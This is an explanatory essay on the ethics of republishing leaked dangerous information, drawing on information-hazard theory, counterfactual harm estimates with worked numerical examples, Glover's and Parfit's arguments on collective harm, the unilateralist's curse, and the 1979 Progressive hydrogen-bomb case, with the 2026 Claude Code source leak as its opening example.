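# Republishing Dangerous Information After It Has Leaked

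## What it means to republish a leak

Republishing a leak means making secret or private material available again after it has got out without the consent of whoever controls it. Examples include a newspaper printing extracts from stolen diplomatic cables, a researcher sharing a file of stolen passwords, and a hobbyist hosting a copy of an AI model that its developer meant to keep in-house. Some of this material can help people do serious harm, and those who pass it on tend to argue that the damage is already done because the material is out. They are sometimes right, depending on who already had the material and what the second publisher adds.

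Around the start of April 2026, a user of an internet forum faced a small version of this choice after the AI company Anthropic accidentally shipped the source code of its programming tool Claude Code. The user opened a thread called *The Claude Code Source Leak* and told the moderators that discussion would do no additional damage, since the news was presumably all over Twitter and a thousand copies of the code already existed. The user added that they might be missing something, and invited the moderators to delete the thread if so.

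The same post gave another reason for calm, which was that the dangerous part of Claude is its weights, and those had not leaked. Fortune (2026) also reported that the weights had not leaked. Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model. This second reason is probably more important than the first. If the leaked files cannot do much harm, it hardly matters how many copies there are, so the argument that copies already exist is needed only when the material is dangerous.

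### The argument and its gaps

Written out, the forum user's first reason looks like this:

1. The material is already public.
2. Anyone who wants it can get it.
3. So another copy harms no one.

The conclusion does not follow without a further premise, that a copy can do harm only by giving the material to someone who could not otherwise have had it. Images of child abuse are one counterexample, because each new viewing counts as a further abuse of the victim, however many people have already seen the picture. The second premise is also about what people *can* get, while the conclusion depends more on what they have, or would have got anyway. Many people never get things they could, because they don't know the things exist or don't care to look.

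Computer scientists who work with stolen data have been making versions of this argument for years. In *Ethical issues in research using datasets of illicit origin*, Thomas, Pastrana and colleagues (2017) examined 28 papers on such data and collected their justifications. Some researchers said that others had used the data before them. Others said that the data were public, that any harm had already occurred, or that criminals had the data too and defenders needed to keep up. Thomas and colleagues call the appeal to earlier users a poor argument, since the earlier work may have been wrong and the new work may do something different with the data. They also point out that a researcher can do harm by applying a new technique to public data, for instance to identify the anonymous people in it. They take the claim of "no additional harm" more seriously, but say that researchers have to make it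 true by identifying no one and may also have to store the data securely.

Thomas and colleagues also discuss a remark by the password researcher Bonneau, who took care that his work did not publish any user data that was not already public. They observe that, by this standard, it is wrong to leak a password database and also wrong to make a leaked one more available than it would otherwise be, which is what republishing it does.

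Republishing a leak may be legal, but that does not settle whether it is ethical. *Is it ethical to use hacked data in scientific research?* (2021) accepts that studies of hacked data appear lawful, because the researchers took no part in the hack and the files were openly available, but argues that research integrity requires more than lawfulness.

### Some definitions

The vocabulary in this area is loose. *Ethical conundrums* (2025), a case study on using hacked data to research far-right extremism, lists "hacked, stolen, breached, leaked" as terms for data put online without consent. In this report, a *leak* is any release of material without the consent of whoever controls it, whether through theft, insider disclosure or accident. The Claude Code release was an accident. Anthropic told Fortune that human error in packaging had caused it and that nobody had breached its security.

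*Republication* is any later act that makes the leaked material available again. Hosting a full copy is the obvious case, but quoting, linking, summarising and translating also count. These acts can differ greatly in what they add, which is one reason not to automatically judge a forum thread about a leak the same way as a mirror of the leaked files.

A publisher who has doubts has options between printing everything and printing nothing. *Redaction* means publishing a document with its harmful details removed. *Withholding* means not publishing the material at all, or giving it only to vetted people. One group of password researchers in the survey by Thomas and colleagues withheld leaked lists by treating them as confidential and offering them only to legitimate researchers who agreed to ethical standards. A team that studied 151 pieces of malicious software came closer to redaction by releasing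 measurements of the code but not the code itself.

### What "public" can mean

The argument's first premise is usually true in some sense of "public," but the second premise holds only in a stronger sense than the one that makes the first true.

Material can be public without being easy to find, for example if someone posted it once in a place that few people visit. It can also turn up in an ordinary search without being widely known. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, gives an example from biology. Anyone familiar with synthetic biology could have said that laboratories were able to assemble large poxviruses, since scientists had already built far larger genomes and published the results. But most people would not connect a paper on synthetic yeast chromosomes with dangerous viruses. When a team assembled horsepox, a relative of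 smallpox, news articles made the connection for them.

Material can also be public without anyone in a position to know having confirmed that it is genuine. In *United States v. Zubaydah*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2022) had to decide whether the lack of confirmation matters. Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner at Guantanamo Bay, wanted evidence from two CIA contractors about his treatment at a secret detention site in Poland. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Zubaydah* recounts that organisations outside the government had already named the site. A lower court had reasoned that a state secret "must first be a 'secret'" (quoted in Forever Wars' *Trust The CIA About What It Should Cover Up, Says Supreme Court*). The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the government may sometimes block confirmation or denial of information that has entered the public domain through unofficial sources,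 because the confirmation could itself do significant harm.

The Zubaydah case is good evidence that information can be public without being confirmed. It is weaker evidence about republication in general, because the people Zubaydah wanted to question were insiders. A stranger who reposts a leaked file confirms nothing, but a newspaper that first checks the file with its sources confirms quite a lot. The owner of the material may confirm the most by commenting on it or demanding its removal.

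Legal status is a separate matter, because a document can sit on thousands of computers and remain classified. In 2015 Purdue University, which held a clearance for secret government research, hosted a talk by the journalist Barton Gellman that included classified slides from the National Security Agency. Thomas and colleagues report that the incident counted as a spillage of classified information and that the video of the talk was destroyed. It is hard to see how this hindered any adversary of the United States. Whether a document is still legally secret is therefore about as poor a guide to further harm as whether it is already public.

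### Information hazards

The standard vocabulary for dangerous knowledge comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information "that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Bostrom sets aside false information, though it can also do damage.

He sorts the hazards in two ways. One scheme goes by effect, and runs from enemies who gain strength to disruption of markets and even spoiled surprises. The other goes by the form in which the information travels:

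- A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- An idea hazard lies in a general idea, which may be all that a capable developer needs. Sometimes it is enough to learn that a thing can be done.
- An attention hazard lies in pointing at some potent idea or data, even when these are already known.
- A template hazard lies in offering an example that others can imitate.
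- A signaling hazard lies in what an act of communication reveals about the person who communicates.
- An evocation hazard lies in the manner of telling, as when a vivid account stirs up something that dry prose would have left asleep.

The attention hazard matters most for leaks because every new mention can renew it, while much of the data hazard may be gone once a sequence or blueprint is out. Bostrom explains that someone who wants to do harm has to search through a huge number of possible methods, and anyone who singles out the potent ones shortens that search. He says explicitly that further discussion of an idea can do harm even when the idea is already in the public domain.

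In at least one historical case, according to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018), American concern about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to begin its own bioterror programme. *Hashmarks* (2023), a proposal for testing AI systems on dangerous topics without revealing the answers, quotes what seems to be a statement from the same episode, in which the group says it took an interest only after "the enemy drew our attention to them". One episode cannot tell us how often this happens, but it does show that drawing attention to something already known can do harm.

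Bostrom's paper catalogues these harms, but he says he is not trying to determine how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of information. So his including "attention hazard" as a category is not an argument against any particular republication. Suppression also carries risks, because an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt may conclude that the hidden information is valuable. Lewis and colleagues warn that a loud public quarrel over whether a release should have happened also draws attention to its contents.

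### What a second publication can add

If one more copy does harm, it does so by adding something that was missing before. There seem to be six main candidates.

- Reach: one post that linked to the Claude Code files drew more than 29 million views within days, as the University of Hong Kong's *Claude’s code* (2026) notes.
- Ease of finding: an encyclopedia article that gathers references to papers on dangerous viruses saves its reader the search.
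- Authentication: a contractor who worked at a secret prison confirms where it was.
- Assembly of scattered pieces, or a clearer explanation: a reporter spells out what an obscure technical result makes possible.
- Attention: officials keep warning about a type of weapon, and a terrorist group begins to look into it.
- Permanence: Anthropic withdrew its faulty package promptly, but according to *Inside Claude Code* users had by then copied it more than 40,000 times.

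Reach and explanation often work together. *Some information is too dangerous to be on the internet* (2025) gives an example of what the security writer Bruce Schneier calls "technique propagation". A few specialists can know how to cheat a coin-operated telephone without causing much of a problem, but the problem grows when somebody turns the trick into a program that any phone owner can download, because its users don't have to understand the trick. A republisher who tidies up leaked material or rewrites it as plain steps may be doing the same thing on a smaller scale.

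The danger added by assembling leaked information depends on which pieces are still missing. Many dangerous projects need several pieces of knowledge. Lewis and colleagues argue that a single piece is less hazardous when more of the others are unknown, and that the piece hardest to discover is the most hazardous. Repeating the easy part of a leak may therefore add almost no danger, while a footnote that supplies the hard part could add more than the original leak did.

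Every copier can argue that a leak is already everywhere, and this becomes true partly because people act on it while it is still false. Esvelt writes that citing or linking to hazards that are already public "may seem nearly harmless", but that each instance contributes to a tragedy of the commons, in which many small acts together put dangerous details within everyone's reach. He deliberately left the references out of his own passage on the subject. The forum user counted a thousand copies of Claude Code. Whoever made the tenth could have pointed to the nine before it, when a takedown might still have worked.

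### What it can add for the good

The same acts can prevent harm, and an estimate that leaves this out is no better than the argument it replaces.

People whose secrets have leaked need a warning. Thomas and colleagues contrast two services built on stolen passwords. One sold anyone access to the passwords until the authorities arrested its operators. The other, Have I Been Pwned, tells people whether their data appear in a leak without ever showing a password.

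Defenders can also learn from a leak. After Edward Snowden leaked documents from the National Security Agency in 2013, internet engineers used them to work out what mass surveillance could do and to design protocols that would make it harder. Public attention can help too. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019) points out that keeping quiet about voice cloning may deny some criminals the idea, but public concern may be what gets technology platforms to build tools that detect it. Whether it is better to keep quiet or raise concern will depend on whether a defence is within reach.

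The Panama Papers, the leaked files of a law firm that set up offshore companies, brought scrutiny and accountability. Journalists published many reports from the files, along with part of the data. One scholar used the leak to study new tax laws and found that they had changed the use of offshore companies. Europol, the European police agency, identified 3,500 criminals among the firm's clients. Exposure hurt those people, but Bostrom would not count that as a risk in the relevant sense, since he accepts that harming people is sometimes right. Exposure also hurt clients who had done nothing illegal or unethical, and that harm had no such justification.

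Neither Have I Been Pwned nor the Panama Papers journalists had to publish all of the leaked material. Two researchers studying the crowdfunding site Patreon declined to use a stolen copy of its database at all, partly because they could collect what they needed from the site's public pages. If a benefit remains after redaction, or people can get it another way, it is a reason to do the research or reporting but not yet a reason to republish the dangerous part.

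This leads fairly directly to the questions to ask about any leak, whether of a bomb design or an AI model. Who could already get the material, and in what sense was it public? What further harm and good did republishing it do? Which details did the publisher remove, and which should it have removed?

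## How the further harm of one more copy is estimated

The harm that one more copy does depends on who would have got the material without it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, call this *counterfactual possession*, the extent to which potential attackers would have obtained the knowledge without the publication. They were writing about AI researchers releasing new results, but the idea applies at least as well to leaks, because after a leak some people certainly have the material already.

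Shevlane and Dafoe say an attacker can acquire knowledge by discovering it, getting it from other attackers, or reading it when somebody else publishes it. How easy this is varies a lot from person to person. They place the people who gain most from a publication in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the knowledge but not skilled enough to discover it. Where the zone lies depends on the material. An insight that only a handful of scientists could have had may help even very capable attackers, while a ready-made program for breaking into computers helps people with almost no skill.

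Arguments for publishing often consider only the most capable attacker. In 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible text, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version to demonstrate that a malicious actor could easily do the same. They showed only that two graduate students at a good university could do it. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against cherry-picking the most capable actors and ask researchers to consider the whole population of wrongdoers, many of whom have access to much less talent and computing power.

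Lewis and colleagues make a similar point about biology. If there are only a few sophisticated bad actors, people can share easily discovered hazards fairly widely, since those actors probably know them already or will soon work them out. If there are many unsophisticated ones, publicising even an easy discovery is risky, because many of them would never have made it themselves.

### A formula and an invented example

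One can turn this into a rough estimate. Sort the people who might misuse the material into groups, multiply four numbers for each group, and add up the results:

**further harm = sum over groups of (number of actors) × (rise in the chance that an actor obtains usable information) × (chance that an actor who has it causes harm) × (size of the harm)**

The second number is a rise, so people who would have had the material anyway add nothing to it. It also covers only usable material, since a person can download a file and be unable to use it. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a publication helps attackers only as far as they can absorb and apply it, which depends on whether they understand it and on how much else they need.

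The numbers in this example are invented. A website is considering republishing a leaked document that describes how to carry out an attack. Ten skilled actors are interested. Each has a 95% chance of obtaining usable information without the website and a 96% chance with it, and each who obtains it has a 10% chance of causing an incident. A thousand unskilled actors are also interested. Republication raises each one's chance of obtaining usable information from 2% to 10%, and each who obtains it has a 0.1% chance of causing an incident. Suppose for now that all incidents are equally bad.

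The skilled group adds 10 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.01 expected incidents, and the unskilled group adds 1,000 × 0.08 × 0.001 = 0.08. The total is 0.09, so if the same situation arose a hundred times, republication would cause about nine more incidents. Eight-ninths of the further harm comes from the unskilled group, even though each of its members is a hundred times less likely than a skilled person to do anything with the information. An estimate based only on the skilled group, nearly all of whom already had the information, would therefore leave out most of the harm.

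This ranking would reverse if an incident caused by a skilled actor were ten times as bad, because the skilled group would then contribute the equivalent of 0.10 ordinary incidents, more than the unskilled group. There are also some harms that unskilled people couldn't cause whatever they read. Lewis and colleagues note that even with perfect knowledge, only large, state-like actors could build a nuclear weapon, whereas a single person could exploit a flaw in a banking program.

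The third number in the formula should describe the people whom the new copy reaches. They are probably less dangerous than the average for their group, because the most determined members looked for the information earlier, and this lowers the estimate. The formula also treats the number of interested actors as fixed, but a prominent republication may interest new people (the attention hazard). The new copy can raise these newcomers' chance the most, because it starts near zero.

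### Taking out the hardest step

Suppose the website removes the hardest step before it publishes. The skilled actors can work out the missing step, so they gain as much as before. Most of the unskilled actors cannot, so their chance rises only from 2% to 2.5%.

| Version and group | Chance of obtaining usable information | Chance of causing an incident | Expected incidents added |
|---|---|---|---|
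| Full text, 10 skilled actors | 95% → 96% | 10% | 0.01 |
| Full text, 1,000 unskilled actors | 2% → 10% | 0.1% | 0.08 |
| Redacted, 10 skilled actors | 95% → 96% | 10% | 0.01 |
| Redacted, 1,000 unskilled actors | 2% → 2.5% | 0.1% | 0.005 |

The total falls by five-sixths, from 0.09 to 0.015. This is the arithmetic behind Lewis and colleagues' warning about the hardest piece.

Redaction may help less than this in practice, since the full document is still available. If the redacted article prompts readers to look for it, the unskilled actors' chance might rise to 5%, which would bring the total to 0.04. The document may also lack the hardest step, which Lewis and colleagues say can be tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists seldom write down. In that case there is nothing to redact, but the unskilled actors would not have made much progress with the full text either.

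The example so far leaves out defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe ask the same questions about defenders as about attackers, including whether they would have known anyway. They then ask whether a fix exists and how hard it is to spread. A software company can often write a patch within weeks and send it to users automatically. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. He wrote that no simple and fully effective remedy existed short of giving up master keys.

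A fix can change the estimate a great deal. In the invented example, the expected number of incidents is 0.97 without the website, nearly all of them from the skilled actors who have the document, and 1.06 with the full text on the website. If the article prompted a fix that halved everyone's chance of causing harm, the second figure would drop to 0.53, and the further harm would be negative. Even a fix that cut the chance by a tenth would slightly more than offset the harm added by republication. So the claim that criminals already have the material can be a decent argument for publishing, provided that a defence is available, defenders would not have built it anyway, and a private warning would not have been enough.

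### When copies pile up

How much another copy raises an actor's chance of finding the material also depends on how many copies already exist. Suppose an actor has a 5% chance of finding each obscure copy, regardless of which others the actor has found. With *n* copies, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, so the *n*th copy adds 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹. The first copy adds 5 percentage points, the 20th about 1.9, and the 100th about 0.03. Anyone who thinks another copy is harmless because a thousand already exist is relying on the added chance shrinking in a similar way.

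The curve covers only obscure copies. After twenty of them, 36% of the actors still haven't found the material. If an outlet that half of the actors read then publishes it, the share who have found it rises by about 18 percentage points, more than nine times the increase from the 20th obscure copy. After a hundred obscure copies, the same outlet would add only about 0.3 of a percentage point.

That last figure depends heavily on the assumption that finding one copy doesn't make an actor more likely to find another. This is probably false, since people who search for leaked files tend to find several copies while everyone else finds none. If a fifth of the actors search and have a 25% chance of finding any given copy, and the rest never look, the average chance per copy is still 5%. But the 20th copy then adds only about 0.02 of a percentage point, because nearly all the searchers already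 have the material. The outlet adds about 40 points, because the actors who don't search still lack it, and it would add as much even after a thousand obscure copies. If everyone who searches also reads the outlet, it still adds 30 points.

The existence of a thousand copies is a good argument for adding another obscure mirror, but a poor one for putting the information on a front page. Even for the mirror, the argument can fail if lawyers are getting the copies removed one by one, because a mirror added late may be the only one left in a year, which cannot be known from counting today's copies.

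The hundred copies also make it hard to say who did the damage. In the simple model, where actors find copies independently, taking down any one of the hundred copies would lower an actor's chance of finding the material by 0.03 of a percentage point. These differences add up to about 3 points, but the hundred copies together raised the chance from zero to more than 99%. If each host's harm is the difference their own copy makes, nearly all of the harm is not attributed to any host.

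### If nobody makes a difference

Philosophers know this as a problem for consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results. As Kagan (2011) describes it in *Do I Make a Difference?*, consequentialism condemns an act only when it makes a difference, and in these cases no single act does, although the results are bad when enough people act.

Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, a Polish translation of his 1975 English essay, starts with a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if the country did no such research, but says that if he refuses, someone else will do it. Glover observes that almost any crime could be excused this way, because someone will always take the job of hired killer. But he thinks the argument is very hard to answer for anyone who judges acts by their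 consequences.

Part of Glover's answer is that many harms come in degrees. During a power shortage, one person's heater may lengthen everyone's blackout by a hundredth of a second, which nobody notices. Glover counts this as a real harm because, if a hundred such acts together make a noticeable difference, each has done a hundredth of it. He imagines a hundred armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch. The next week, troubled by conscience, they come back and each take a single bean from each of the hundred villagers' bowls. No bandit takes a noticeable amount from anybody, but the villagers still go hungry.

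In an election, unlike in Glover's example of the stolen beans, a vote that does not tip the result does not affect who wins. Early copies of a leak seem to be like the beans, each adding a little harm, while later copies are like surplus votes. Under Glover's rule about fractions, early copiers are therefore responsible for a share of the harm, but late copiers can still argue that others had already done the damage.

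Glover turns to side effects in cases like these. A scientist who refuses the job may influence colleagues and can look for more useful work. Glover pays special attention to what he calls spirals, in which the number of people who do something affects how many others will do it. In a run on a currency, every sale makes other holders more nervous. A copy of a leak can have a similar effect if the next host cites it as proof that the material is everywhere. Glover admits that side effects will not always be enough, since the scientist could be obscure, with a large family and no other prospects. An anonymous mirror that nobody notices is in much the same position.

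Another possible reply is that republishing can be unfair. Pomona College's course notes *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) describe Glover's view that someone who stops helping to push a car makes the others push harder, while someone who stays home on election day burdens nobody. The notes object that shirking may be unfair even if it burdens nobody. A website that takes readers from its competitors by publishing while they hold back looks unfair on either view.

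### Harms that people do together

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, keeps the counterfactual test, under which an act harms people only if they would have been harmed less had the agent acted otherwise. He rejects the alternative of crediting each person with an equal share of the total effect. Suppose four people are enough to rescue a hundred trapped miners, and a fifth could either join them or save ten other people alone. If the fifth joined, their share would be twenty lives, but ten people would die needlessly. The same reasoning is a reason not to attribute a hundredth of the damage to each of a hundred hosts of leaked information.

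If two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him, neither gunman made him worse off, given what the other did. Parfit nevertheless argued in 1984 that an act which harms nobody can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. The culprits, in his view, are the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. Here that group includes both gunmen but no bystanders.

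This definition works poorly for leaks. Without the original leaker there would have been no copies, so the smallest group is the leaker alone, and no copier is held responsible. That can't be right if the leaker reached five people and the copiers reached five thousand. The definition works better if "smallest" means a group with no unnecessary members. The leaker is then one such group, and the copiers who together spread the material are another.

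Pre-emption is a more direct objection to the counterfactual test. In one example, X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes, but Y kills him painlessly before it takes effect. The test implies that Y did him no harm, which sounds absurd. A website that publishes a file on Monday is in Y's position if a rival would certainly have published it on Tuesday, and it could use the test to claim that it did at most one day's worth of harm.

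Parfit defends the test with a variant of the story in which Y can save another person's life, but only by an act that also kills the poisoned man at once and without pain. Parfit thinks that Y ought to do it, since the man is about to die painfully anyway and loses nothing by it. Y's act affects the man in the same way in both stories, so if it doesn't harm him in the second, it doesn't harm him in the first either. Y must therefore act wrongly in the first story because X and Y together killed him.

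This seems right for the Monday website too, as long as "certainly" is true. Rivals who say they will publish do not always do so, and a day can matter a great deal to people who need to change their passwords.

In *What We Together Do*, a draft he marked as very rough, Parfit (1988) withdrew the appeal to groups. He now thought it was enough to assess single acts, judging people by what they had reason to expect when they acted. A gunman who did not know about the other one expected to kill, so he acted wrongly even though his bullet made no difference. If the two had agreed on the plan, each acted wrongly in agreeing, because this made the other's shot more likely. Where many people each expect the rest to go ahead, holding back cannot make things worse and may make them better if enough others do the same. So they should hold back if there is any chance of that, at least when they lose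 nothing by it.

Parfit's later view suits leaks better, because people who post a copy rarely know how many others exist or who has seen them. They should ask what difference their copy can be *expected* to make, given that uncertainty. If a host thinks their copy is equally likely to be the first or the hundredth, then on the simple model above it adds about 2.5 points on average, roughly eighty times what it would add if it were certainly the hundredth. This view also implies that some late copiers, who have good reason to think that everyone has the material, do almost no further harm, and it seems better to admit this than to invent a share of harm for them.

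Shevlane and Dafoe, by contrast, want researchers to decide without considering whether others will soon publish the same thing or whether a new paper would add little to the earlier literature. They want researchers to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This question resembles "what if everyone did that?", and Glover objects to such tests. If the question takes in all the relevant facts, including what others will do anyway, it seems to give the same answer as asking about the single act. If it ignores those facts, it can give terrible advice, such as that a country should disarm alone because it would be good if all countries disarmed.

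Shevlane and Dafoe's question is sensible for a journal or a professional body, which can set a rule for many people, but less suitable for someone holding one leaked file. That person cannot undo the copies that already exist, and ignoring them would mean treating a document on every front page like a secret. But the person's decision may affect whether others make more copies, since some of them may be waiting to see who publishes first.

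### "People can already do this"

A related argument is based on a smaller version of the same harm. A few university virology students could in principle misuse what they learn, but nobody wants to close the departments. On this argument, spreading the same knowledge much more widely must therefore also be acceptable.

*If a little is good, is more better?*, an online post, argues that good and bad effects need not grow at the same rate. Suppose that everyone who learns biology does a little good, but each learner also has a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe that wipes out all the good. The chance of catastrophe is about 1% with a hundred learners and above 99.99% with a hundred thousand. As invented values, suppose each learner does one unit of good and a catastrophe does a thousand units of harm on top of erasing the good. The expected value of teaching biology is then about +89 units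 for a hundred people and about −995 for a hundred thousand.

The argument from the smaller version would be sound if benefits and harms grew in proportion, because a thousand times the scale would then bring a thousand times the net benefit. Another reason they might not is that a degree takes years and tends to select for talent and patience, so people who learn only from an easier source may differ from those who earn a degree.

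With leaks, the premise is often doubtful too, since people may tolerate the existing level of harm only because they can't undo it. Even where the premise is true, it supplies only half of the estimate. In the website example, it gives the 2% of unskilled actors who would have the information anyway, but not the increase to 10% that republication would cause. In debates about releasing AI models, the missing half is called marginal risk.

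### Deciding on a poor estimate

Nobody knows these numbers for a real leak. A publisher can estimate how many people will read an article, and experiments can sometimes test whether a document helps novices get any further. The chance that a person who has the information will use it is mostly guesswork. If it were 0.01% rather than 0.1% for the unskilled actors in the example, their contribution would fall from 0.08 expected incidents to 0.008, slightly below the skilled group's. The formula is probably most useful for finding which guess a decision depends on.

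Lewis and colleagues say that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, since underestimating it tends to do more harm than overestimating it. But caution can also make an overestimate harder to correct. They describe researchers who reported a new type of botulinum toxin in 2013 and withheld its genetic sequence because they believed existing antitoxins did not work against it. The secrecy limited who could check this claim, and when other laboratories obtained strains that produced the toxin, their results contradicted it.

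A publisher also should not round a small chance down to zero. In his 1984 book, Parfit imagines nuclear engineers who ignore any risk of one in a million. With many components in many reactors running every day, they would have a catastrophe fairly soon. The 100th obscure copy adds only 0.03 of a percentage point to each actor's chance of getting the material, but if 100,000 people might misuse it, about 31 more of them would have it.

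Another reason to wait is that it leaves the choice open, since publishers can rarely take a copy back once it is out. Waiting helps most when they will soon learn something useful, such as whether a patch is coming or a takedown has worked. It helps less after a leak than before one, because someone else has already done much of what can't be undone. Waiting can be a mistake if victims need a warning now.

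The number of people who face the same choice also matters. Suppose twenty newsrooms hold the same file, and publishing it would do more harm than good. If each newsroom judges the matter separately and has a 10% chance of getting it wrong, the chance that at least one publishes is 88%. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) shows that when several well-meaning agents each act on their own judgement, an initiative goes ahead more often than is best. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this with the winner's curse at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, since everybody else thought the item was worth less. The EA Forum (2022) gives leaking information about weapons as one of its standard examples, and lists remedies such as deciding as a group or deferring to the group's other members.

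Because of the unilateralist's curse, the first publication is only weak evidence to a second publisher that the material is safe, since the first publisher may have been whoever worried least. The same problem can recur when somebody is the first to link to the file, explain it in plain language, or put it before a large audience.

*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not support the case against acting alone, and reports that Bostrom and his co-authors concede this. The objection is serious for leaks, because a rule of always deferring to more cautious colleagues would also have stopped some disclosures that the public needed. If nineteen newsrooms have declined to publish, they may have feared legal trouble rather than harm from the material. An editor at a twentieth can easily ask for their reasons without promising to agree.

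## Two court cases on secrets already out: the hydrogen bomb article and Spycatcher

When a government asks a court to stop a publication, the publisher sometimes replies that the secret is already out and the harm is done. An American judge rejected this argument in 1979, in a case about an article on the hydrogen bomb. Britain's highest court accepted it in 1988, in a case about a spy's memoirs.

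### How Morland pieced together the design

Howard Morland was a freelance writer and former Air Force captain who had taken only a few science courses at university. He wanted the United States to give up its nuclear weapons, and he thought his lectures would go better if he could show people a model of a hydrogen bomb and open it up. The design was secret, so he tried to deduce it.

Morland (2005) described the search in a talk at a law school symposium. He compared drawings in two encyclopedias and interviewed five prominent experts, but none of them both knew the secret and would help. A left-wing magazine, *The Progressive*, then commissioned an article and gave him $500 for travel, and he took the official tours of six of the seven factories that made the bomb's parts. In November 1978 a veteran of the wartime atomic bomb project looked at one of the encyclopedia drawings and mentioned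 something the design would need. Morland realised how the two drawings might fit together, and by December he had a design he thought was suitable to publish.

In February 1979 the magazine sent the finished article to the Department of Energy, which is responsible for American nuclear weapons, and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that a significant part was classified. They offered to help rewrite that part so the magazine could publish the rest. The editors refused, and in March the government sued.

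The government's lawyers admitted that some of the information was already public, but argued that public facts can become dangerous, and therefore secret, when someone combines them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave them some support, because its definition of restricted data covers everything about nuclear weapon design that the government has not declassified, with no exception for what private citizens work out for themselves. Lawyers call such information "born secret."

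They also argued that the judge should compare the new article's practical effect with that of earlier disclosures, not just ask whether the information was "in the public domain." This is close to asking whether the article would cause further harm, and it seems a better argument than the one about when a fact becomes secret.

Judge Robert Warren granted an injunction on 26 March. In his opinion for the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), he accepted that a hydrogen bomb can't be built in a basement, because it takes a large industry and many scientists. But he thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. He noted that French physicists in the late 1930s had left an elementary idea out of their equation for a nuclear chain reaction, and that no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. A country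 that could build the bomb, but might spend years looking for the design, is in the Goldilocks zone that Shevlane and Dafoe describe.

Warren also compared the mistakes he might make. Wrongly silencing the magazine would damage press freedom, but people can repeal bad laws and correct judges' errors, whereas wrongly letting it publish might help bring about a nuclear war. This reasoning is sound only if publication would make such a war noticeably more likely. Without that condition, a judge could use it to ban almost anything conceivably linked to a catastrophe.

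He could see no reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. Some of the magazine's allies had thought much the same. In *Born Secret*, DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues (1981), four physicists who later helped the defence, recall reviewing a draft for the magazine before the lawsuit. Most of them thought the article would do no harm, but they also thought Morland could criticise secrecy just as well with much less detail. The managing editor, Sam Day, disagreed because he saw dispelling the mystique around the bomb as one of the article's main benefits.

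### Two reports on an open shelf

In May 1979 a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found UCRL-4725, a 1956 report on weapons tests, on an open shelf in the library at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. He mailed copies to newspapers. The government had declassified that report and another, UCRL-5280, by mistake. Both sides in the lawsuit agreed that UCRL-5280 revealed the three concepts the government called the essential secret of the hydrogen bomb.

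The GAO, the auditing agency of the U.S. Congress, investigated how this had happened and published its findings in *Erroneous Declassification of Nuclear Weapons Information* (1979). Between 1971 and 1976, a programme had declassified nearly 1.5 million documents. To save time, the people in charge took shortcuts and used some reviewers who did not understand the reports or the rules. One very sensitive document was available to the public from July 1975 until May 1979, and nobody kept a record of who had read or copied it.

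The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction because the government had itself put the secret on a library shelf. He refused in June, in his second ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). After reading the sworn statements about access to the reports, he found it "a matter of conjecture" whether foreign scientists or agents had obtained the vital data. He added that an earlier release should not bind the government if it later decides that further release would endanger national security. The reports had therefore not legally entered the public domain, even though people had been able to walk in and read them.

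Warren was right not to assume that other countries had the report just because it had been available. Suppose there was an even chance that a particular country had already copied it. Publishing the same information would then do half as much expected harm through that country as if the library had never made its mistake. The chance that the country already had a copy reduces the expected harm without eliminating it, so it would be wrong to ignore the reports' earlier release.

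His rule that an earlier release does not bind the government is more doubtful. It makes sense when officials can still retrieve most of the copies, but Abel (2015), in *Do You Have to Keep the Government's Secrets?*, describes a case where they couldn't. In 2000 an auditor of the American missile defence programme gave Congress about fifty recommendations in public testimony, and the *Congressional Record* printed them. When a congressional subcommittee wanted to follow them up four years later, it learned that the Defense Department had classified them. Foreign governments could still read them, but the subcommittee could no longer discuss them in open session. Abel argues more generally that classifying a public document again keeps it out of public debate without keeping it from enemies.

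The Progressive also pointed to articles in a Milwaukee newspaper and a magazine about fusion. Warren found them vague and speculative, and held that only Morland's article described all three concepts accurately and in detail. He relied partly on an earlier court ruling that classified information is not in the public domain until an official discloses it, because readers discount rumours. This is reasonable, but it applies much better to the newspaper articles than to the reports, because anyone who found a weapons laboratory's own report in the laboratory's library had little reason to doubt it.

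### How the government lost its case

The lawsuit itself helped authenticate the article. Government witnesses, trying to show that the article was dangerous, said publicly that it described real American weapons. DeVolpi and colleagues complained in a letter to a senator that their statements confirmed something nobody could have deduced from public information. The Department of Energy classified the letter in response, but a student newspaper at Berkeley published it anyway.

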